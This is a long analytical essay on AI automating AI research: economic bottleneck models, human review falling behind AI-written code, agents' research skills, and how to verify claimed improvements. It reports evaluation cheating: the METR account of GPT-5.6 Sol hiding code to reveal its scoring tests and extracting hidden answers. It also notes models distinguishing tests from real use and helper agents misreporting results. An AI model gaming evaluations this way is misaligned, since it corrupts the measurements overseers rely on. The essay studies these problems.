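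Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, about 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Productivity here means output for a given amount of capital and labor. By analogy, an AI that only got better at coding would add less and less to AI research, and most of the long-run gain would have to come from AI taking over other tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a similar example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

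If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that economists and AI companies disagree about growth mostly because they differ in how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

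These dates are weak evidence about AI research. The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks businesses had automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call heroic. An economy also includes farming, nursing and construction, whereas AI research happens mostly on computers and could be automated much faster. The argument about weak links still holds, because it depends on σ being below 1 and on some tasks remaining human, however quickly the others are automated.

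### Less human attention for each result

In the task model, people do the remaining tasks themselves. In a real laboratory, much of the remaining work is instructing agents and checking their output, and this work grows as the agents produce more. If 100 researchers each work 40 hours a week and the laboratory produces 400 results a week, each result can get ten hours of human attention. At 4,000 results, each can get only one hour. The laboratory must then hire more people, produce fewer results or examine each one less closely.

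He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that mostly did the last of these. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to the shared code, and a colleague usually reviews it before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm put no limit on what developers could spend on commercial AI coding tools, so He, Agarwal and colleagues regard the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

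Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate AI's effect from other causes of this rise, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. The estimates cover the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 of whom never adopted AI tools. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain came later, as use accumulated.

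Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, and neither gain was statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also found little sign that developers had gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

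Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of human reviewers rose only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, and the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

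The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, so the amount of careful human review at the firm grew only roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers, as one would expect if human attention were the fixed input. The data on AI spending are also consistent with this. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while output per developer rose 1.7-fold. This comparison cannot give a value for σ, because Claude Code was also replacing another tool and developers were still learning to use it.

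It is less clear whether the thinner review did any harm. Developers did not revert a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. Perhaps much of the human review had been unnecessary, or AI reviewers did it well enough, in which case review was never a firm bottleneck. But these measures would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The danger may be greater in research, because a faulty experiment can produce a plausible number that other researchers then build on, instead of crashing as a faulty program often does.

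AI companies seem to be moving in the same direction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements from people who work there. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore and that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of models' work. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said there was no choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another copy had produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a stage that Anthropic is working toward in which hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people intervene only in exceptional cases.

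These are remarks by individuals, and heavy users of AI may be more inclined to make them. Bodkin and colleagues also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Code from accounts that run fleets of agents received far fewer comments. Comments per line are a crude measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and write nothing. Still, the finding supports their main point that the volume of AI output can overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece becomes too difficult for an expert to understand.

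Under one proposal, independent auditors would pick out contributions and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If those people could not, work on the contribution would stop until they could. The audits would take little time, because auditors would check only a sample. But researchers would have to understand all their work in case an auditor chose it. A company that enforced this strictly would be choosing to keep the human bottleneck for the sake of safety, because it could not produce results faster than its staff could understand them.

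### Ten times as many researchers, or researchers ten times as fast

An AI workforce can grow in number, and its members can also think faster. The task model counts only the total amount of work, but the difference matters in research. Ten times as many researchers can try ten times as many separate ideas, though some will duplicate one another's work and, as Liang argued, they cannot speed up a chain of insights. Researchers who think ten times as fast can try just as many ideas and also speed up the chain, at least until they have to wait for an experiment.

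In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use three imaginary companies to think about how far AI work can substitute for that of human researchers. Their argument is a more careful version of the reply to Newman about a company with 300 very slow researchers. The companies all have the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100, a common AI chip.

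| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

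NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over all the research. Its AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. It has correspondingly fewer chips because the same computation has to last all 50 years.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labor stops being useful.

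The example assumes that additional researchers are worth far less than additional speed. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a fivefold increase in staff, from 800 to 4,000, multiplies useful labor by 5^0.7, or about 3.1, and that a further fiftyfold increase, to 200,000, multiplies it by 50^0.3, or about 3.2. At the second exponent, ten times as many researchers would do only twice as much useful work. They chose these exponents to be cautious about the value of a huge workforce, so most of AutomatedCorp's advantage has to come from speed and quality.

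One objection is that companies already balance their spending between staff and computing power, so taking labor away from NormalCorp could hurt much more than adding labor would help, as a σ below 1 between labor and compute would imply. Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this with a wheat farm, which would produce far less with a hundredth of the water but hardly more with 100 times the water. They reply that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without any sign that researchers and chips are useful only in a narrow range of proportions. A reader answered that the relevant input is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, and that this number had not grown in the same way.

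Apart from having slow researchers, SlowCorp may do badly because today's research methods don't suit its conditions. It has 625,000 chips per researcher but only one week to use them, which is too short for a normal large training run. Today's methods were developed at companies with far fewer chips per person and far more time. If AI research had always taken place under SlowCorp's conditions, researchers would probably have automated more of their routine experiments and found ways to train models in a day. With such methods, SlowCorp would trail NormalCorp by less, and the comparison would suggest a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. It is hard to say how much smaller, because nobody knows what those methods would look like.

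Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge further asymmetries. People lose more when their time shrinks from a year to a week than they would gain from having 50 years, because a week is barely enough to get started. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, who may account for much of a company's progress, while AutomatedCorp gains many more researchers about as good as NormalCorp's best. Their general answer is to imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than humans. The aliens could make every argument for diminishing returns that people make today, and they would be wrong about what faster researchers could achieve. The analogy is a good reason not to assume that extra labor is already nearly useless, but it does not show that the gain would be tenfold, and the numbers remain guesses.

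The thought experiment also applies only after AI has taken over all the research. Working at 50 times human speed, 200,000 AI researchers do as much in a year as 10 million full-time human researchers. If NormalCorp's 4,000 people still had to direct and review that work, each would be responsible for the output of 2,500 full-time human researchers. If a person took one day to make a decision, AI researchers waiting for it would lose the equivalent of 50 days of human work each.

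## Which research tasks are hardest to automate

Amdahl's law and the task model show how much the remaining human tasks matter, but not which tasks will remain. A useful guide is how easily a company can train a model to do a given task. Reinforcement learning works well if the automatic scorer is accurate, results arrive quickly and the company can produce many practice tasks. As Naam points out, formal mathematics, games such as chess and parts of programming meet these conditions, and a machine can practise them without waiting for people or the physical world. Choosing a research direction meets almost none of these conditions. The result may take months, and experienced researchers often can't explain how they choose.

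### Writing code

Coding was once a slow part of AI research. In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers and found that they came up with hypotheses quickly but took a long time to implement them. AI has now automated coding further than any other step in the research. Code is unusually easy to score, because automatic tests can often check it within minutes.

Anthropic reports that it could trace more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026 to Claude, up from the low single digits before it released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated. People therefore wrote less than a fifth of the new code, though they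 still set the goals for it. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original program was and that real training runs speed up less. The task is also ideal for AI because every attempt produces an exact score.

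Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output through faster coding alone. The calculation is based on the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code and standard economic assumptions. Others at METR disagree with the result, and Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did. The calculation also assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful because Anthropic expects the eightfold figure to overstate the gain in productivity.

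Not all code is easy for AI, as the 25% rate for OpenAI's model-serving code shows. Automatic tests can check that a program runs correctly, but they are less useful for checking that it does what the researcher wanted.

### Running and debugging experiments

Running an experiment involves starting jobs, watching them and finding out why they fail. A crash gives quick, unmistakable feedback, so it is fairly easy to train models to do much of this work. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

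Companies tend to pick successes as examples, but OpenAI has also seen a broader change. Several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Fewer researchers came in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown.

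AI has also become much better at rerunning other people's experiments. Success rates on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. An experiment that goes wrong without crashing is harder to debug, because an agent first has to detect that something is wrong.

### How much direction the agents need

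Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to measure how much research their models can do with little help. Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's contribution to each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task while a person makes the decisions and fits the parts together. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Level 5 is full autonomy, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains would require an AI to identify a problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

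Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. That share was under 1% in February, and by August Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. The index counts work as AI-led only once it reaches level 4, so if much of the work was just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved it across. The threshold is also partly a matter of opinion, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. The lack of any level 5 work is easier to interpret. It means every project still needed some human attention.

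OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" also depends on its definition of the term, which is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to its own data, the agents need a good deal of direction. Over six months of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

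Even short tasks sometimes needed a person. Naam reads OpenAI's chart as showing that agents succeeded alone at 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, ten such tasks in a row would all succeed without help only about 22% of the time if each failure were independent and final. The actual rate is probably higher because agents can often notice and repair their own mistakes, but small failure rates still add up over a long project.

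Agents have needed less help over time. In an earlier Anthropic survey, most employees used Claude often but thought they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to it. Anthropic reported that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session at the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the successes. In open-ended tasks, the engineer did not know what the solution would look like but could usually still tell whether the problem had gone away.

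### Designing an experiment

An experiment needs suitable data, a fair comparison and enough repetitions to answer the question. Designing experiments is harder to train for than coding because a badly designed experiment still produces a result. Agents can still design good experiments when someone gives them a score to improve.

In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. That was about ten times the researchers' combined hours, if the researchers worked 40-hour weeks. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment,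 but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent worked on each question, and one of the original paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, graded its work as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

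The first paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The second, from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The task was to design a detector that warns when new data are of a kind such a model can't handle.

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose framework. It had five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six, and $3,000 to spend on running the model. It also had separate credits for chips, its own computer and full web access. It could start helper agents and send its drafts to several AI reviewers. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept", and their median estimate was 30%.

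Both papers failed, with the personas paper scoring 2 and the detector paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and the only technical fault they could not fix was a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a question about technical failures had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

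The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them too soon. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then argued that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called that conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

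Criticism did not lead either agent to start again with a new approach, although each had spent less than half of its budget for running the model. Their AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But it listed the serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the latest draft. The agents also forgot instructions as the days went by, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

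There was no sign that the agents had invented or hidden results to make their papers more attractive. They dropped their most marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each error. The agents were technically skilled, but they did not know when an idea had received a fair test.

### How much two papers can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias. Still, the graders' criticisms were specific, and the AI reviewers had made many of the same ones. Conference reviewing is inconsistent, and a second committee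 would reject about half of the papers NeurIPS accepts, but scores of 1 and 2 are well below the borderline.

The failures might also have been specific to one model or to OpenClaw, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own framework for agents. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, an improvement on the artificial shifts the first agent had mostly used. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, with little going to a proper test of the best one. It again reported a negative result and made no new contribution.

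The study did not give a skilled researcher the same question and the same six days for comparison, and the original researchers had worked for months with far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they used only one question from each paper, that the Claude agents left resources unused, and that the graders objected mainly to poor choices, not to a lack of experiments. This is a good answer to the complaint that the agents needed more time, but it does not show how much a person could have achieved in six days.

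The experiments are better evidence about full automation than partial automation. A researcher who checked on the personas agent after five hours could have told it to try the other methods it had planned. The check might have taken only a few minutes and could have changed the rest of the project. The study did not test this kind of help, so it cannot show how much human judgment the agents lacked or how long a person would take to supply it.

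It is also unclear how much of the work at AI companies resembles these questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that companies may make much of their progress by improving well-defined scores, as the agents did in Anthropic's supervision project. If so, agents could speed up AI research considerably even if they could not write a good conference paper.

### Choosing what to work on

Beyond designing individual experiments, a laboratory must decide which problems deserve attention, which projects to stop and where its computing power should go. OpenAI reports that people still make these decisions. They may become harder as AI speeds up the other steps, because a laboratory that can test ideas quickly has more of them to choose from. Anthropic has seen a rapid increase in new ideas and projects among its staff, and there are far more than it can pursue.

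Some evidence suggests that models can make small research decisions better than people do, including the early experiment on predicting which of two ideas would do better. Anthropic also studied 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed different models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

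The test favors the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done poorly. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second, it would do better than the researcher overall only if more than about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor, and researchers surely do better than that. The models might still help as advisers, but someone would have to recognize when to take their advice. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number, because it compares models on the same moments.

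Picking the next step in a debugging session is also a much smaller decision than picking a research program. Anthropic argues that the larger decisions may matter less than people think, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic's own success with well-defined projects fits this argument. But someone still has to choose which of many improvements to scale up, and a bad choice can waste a large part of a company's computing power.

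### One skill or many

The shadow evaluations suggest that the ability to make such choices, which researchers often call "research taste", is several skills rather than one. The agents were good at proposing hypotheses and fairly good at finding faults in a draft, but poor at deciding which faults mattered, how much evidence was enough and when to start again. Because people disagree about the tasks that need taste, Epoch AI also tried to divide them more finely than other tasks.

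If the skills that are hardest to automate are separate, AI may take them over one at a time, and people will keep working on whichever remain. If several of them depend on one underlying ability, such as noticing that an approach has failed, a single advance could automate them almost together, and the bottleneck could disappear more quickly. Coauthors disagreed about why agents failed in the shadow evaluations. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had become locked into their early beliefs.

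The hardest task has changed before. Implementation took up much of researchers' time in 2024, and agents have since taken over most of the coding. Most of the coauthors in the shadow evaluations underestimated how well agents would handle the engineering. Anthropic expects that models might learn taste as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles, which they once did badly. But Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which leading models did not improve at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes. An agent that learns so little from its own failures would have trouble developing judgment during a long project.

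Better training could help if companies found a reliable way to score research. AI reviewers might provide one, but the evidence is weak: they correctly rejected both of the agents' papers, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. Companies also have records of many small decisions, like the ones in Anthropic's test, and can often see within hours how each turned out. They make far fewer decisions about a whole research program's direction, and they rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Models may therefore learn to choose the next experiment long before they learn to choose what a laboratory should work on for the next year.

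## Checking that a research improvement is real

When code took weeks to write, labs tested only the ideas their researchers already liked. Agents can now produce many more ideas, but each still needs an experiment to show whether it helps. A model's score can rise for many reasons besides a better method, so useless changes often look good in these experiments. As ideas and code become easier to produce, identifying the real improvements can become the bottleneck.

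A laboratory could skip much of this checking if it trusted its agents completely, but as Liang points out, it would first have to check a lot of their work to learn whether they deserved that trust.

### A thousand candidate changes

Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a training method, and 20 of them help. The laboratory tests each change on a small model. The test passes 80% of the useful changes (its statistical power) and 5% of the useless ones (its false positive rate). So 16 useful changes pass, along with 49 of the 980 useless ones. About three quarters of the apparent improvements are false, even though the test rejects 95% of useless changes.

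The laboratory can then test the 65 survivors again with fresh training runs.

| Round | Changes tested | Useful changes that pass | Useless changes that pass | Share of passes that are useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1,000 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Second | 65 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| Third | 15 | 10.2 | 0.1 | 99% |

A second round of tests on models of the same size adds only 6.5% to the compute used and removes nearly all the false positives, though about three useful changes also fail by chance. If the second round uses models that need ten times as much compute, the figure rises to 65%. A second round also adds a delay, because the laboratory cannot choose what to retest until it has the first results.

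More ideas make checking harder if the average idea gets worse. Suppose the agents propose 10,000 changes, of which only 50 help. After one test, 40 useful and about 498 useless changes remain, so only 7% of the apparent improvements are real. After two tests, 56% are real, and the laboratory needs a third round to get above the 84% it reached before. It ends up with about twice as many useful changes as before, but runs about ten times as many tests.

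Repeating a test only removes errors that differ from one run to the next. If the comparison is unfair or the benchmark measures the wrong thing, a useless change can pass every time.

### Chance and repeated attempts

Two training runs with the same settings but different random seeds produce different models, because the seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares repeating a run with a new seed to measuring an object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. In that project, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the variation captured by the error bars researchers usually report.

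Short tests make the problem worse. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, gave three sets of mathematics problems to nine models 20 times each, varying only the random seed used during the test. Scores typically varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the sets, from the AIME competition, has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by more than three points. The gains that several research groups had reported from reinforcement learning on one small model fell entirely within the variation in the original model's scores. Changing the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8%.

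Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs of such a test. This takes little compute because it repeats only the test and not the training. They found that learning from worked examples did produce consistent improvements, so some gains were real. A test with steadier scores isn't always better at distinguishing models. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), scores on one common benchmark barely fluctuated during training, but they also barely differed among 25 models trained on different data. Scores on another benchmark fluctuated more but separated the models better.

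Trying many changes and reporting the best one makes the result much more likely to be due to luck. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 changes to the transformer that other researchers had proposed as improvements, in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same settings and scored them on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the unmodified model gave a standard deviation of 0.21 points, a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance.

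Of the 19 changes tested, six beat the unmodified model by more than two standard deviations, six did clearly worse, and seven made no detectable difference. But even if none of the changes worked, 19 comparisons, each with a 5% false positive rate, would have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, only two improvements remained. An agent that tried 150 useless changes and reported the best would, on average, show a gain of about 2.6 standard deviations, which is larger than the gains from four of the six apparent improvements.

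### Weak baselines and misleading scores

A new method can also look good because researchers compared it with a poorly tuned version of the old one. Many claims about optimizers, the rules for updating a model's parameters during training, have this fault. Researchers had reported that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that a widely copied AdamW setup used a poor learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the parameters. Correcting that setting alone made training of a small model up to twice as fast, as large a gain as researchers had reported for most of the new optimizers.

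One study tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers separately, then compared them across four model sizes. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Giving every optimizer the same settings would have been unfair, because even similar optimizers can need very different ones. Stopping the runs early could have given the wrong result, because the ranking could change several times before training finished. A fair test therefore requires many complete runs to find good settings for the old method. Agents can arrange those runs, but someone promoting a new method has little reason to use compute on improving the old one.

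Even in a fair comparison, researchers can use the wrong score. They often judge a change by the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting the next word, because loss takes little compute to measure and is fairly steady. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one change to attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another, raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the average benchmark score by 16 points. Another raised the loss more, by 3%, but cut the score by only six points.

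These losses were slightly further from the baseline than they look. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated compute. A careful researcher would therefore have noticed that both changes were harmful, but would have had little indication from the loss that one was so much worse than the other. The benchmarks are also only proxies. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did much worse on the 2025 AIME problems than on the 2024 ones, a sign that their developers had fitted them too closely to the older test.

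### Gains that change with scale

Zhao and colleagues retested some of their changes on models with 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm, one of the two that had survived the strict correction, made training collapse in all three attempts. Adopting every change that passes a small test can therefore do harm, because a collapse late in a full training run could waste months of computation.

The other results were more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. All seven of the promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the unmodified model, including some whose benefit had been unclear at the smaller size. Their order changed a lot, so the small test was better at finding changes that helped than at ranking them. All seven comparisons used the same single run of the unmodified model, so an unlucky run would have made every change look better than it was. But the effect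 of bad luck would have to be considerably larger than at the smaller scale to explain the gains.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately did not tune the settings for each change. This keeps the comparison simple, but a good method can fail because its settings are wrong, as the dispute over optimizers shows. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the best new optimizers' speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times for models of 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Extrapolating that trend would suggest the speedup disappears in the models companies sell. But when Qiu and colleagues used a rule to adjust the learning rate and other settings as the models grew, three of the new optimizers stayed about 1.4 times faster from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, though this advantage quickly vanished with the wrong rule.

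Some of the original skeptics have since found a way to keep more of the gain. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) fixed the size of each block of parameters during training, so that updates changed only its direction. This modification gave Muon, one of the new optimizers, a 20–30% speedup at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. The modified version also beat AdamW in a single comparison at 8 billion parameters, although the researchers chose the settings for that test by hand. The earlier decline in Muon's advantage was therefore at least partly a failure to adapt the method to larger models, and a laboratory that had rejected Muon because of that decline would have lost a useful idea.

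Some of the most valuable ideas may look unremarkable in a small test. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2017's models, the advantage was about 77-fold. Most of the other innovations they tested gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the combined changes gave 7.9-fold. A laboratory that has verified each change separately therefore still has to test them together. The experiments used models of under 30 million parameters, so the extrapolations are long, but the experiments show that a gain measured at one size need not hold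 at another.

Researchers can test an improvement at several model sizes and extrapolate, but this may not be worth the extra compute. *DataDecide* (2025) examined how well small experiments predict which training data will produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. For the same amount of compute, eight extrapolation methods did no better than ranking the results at one small size. That finding concerns the choice of data, and optimizers may behave differently. A test near full size avoids extrapolation but uses compute that the laboratory could have spent on many smaller experiments.

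### When the agent exploits the scorer

An agent can also raise its score without doing the task. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

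METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest was equivalent to nearly seven working weeks.

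None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is satisfactory. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR considered none of the estimates reliable, and instead concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was a reasonable judgment, but a trend can't rule out a sudden jump, and other benchmarks may have loopholes too.

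The model had generated plenty of scores, but deciding what they meant was slow. If agents sometimes cheat, a laboratory must check both the result and how they got it, which adds to the growing load of human review. Closing one loophole is not a permanent fix, because a more capable agent may find another. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and tell tests apart from real use.

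### Where automatic scoring works

Agents can make verifiable progress when a laboratory designs the scoring carefully. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train bad behavior out of small language models. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with a user's mistakes. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research and building on one another's results. Each method they tried got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

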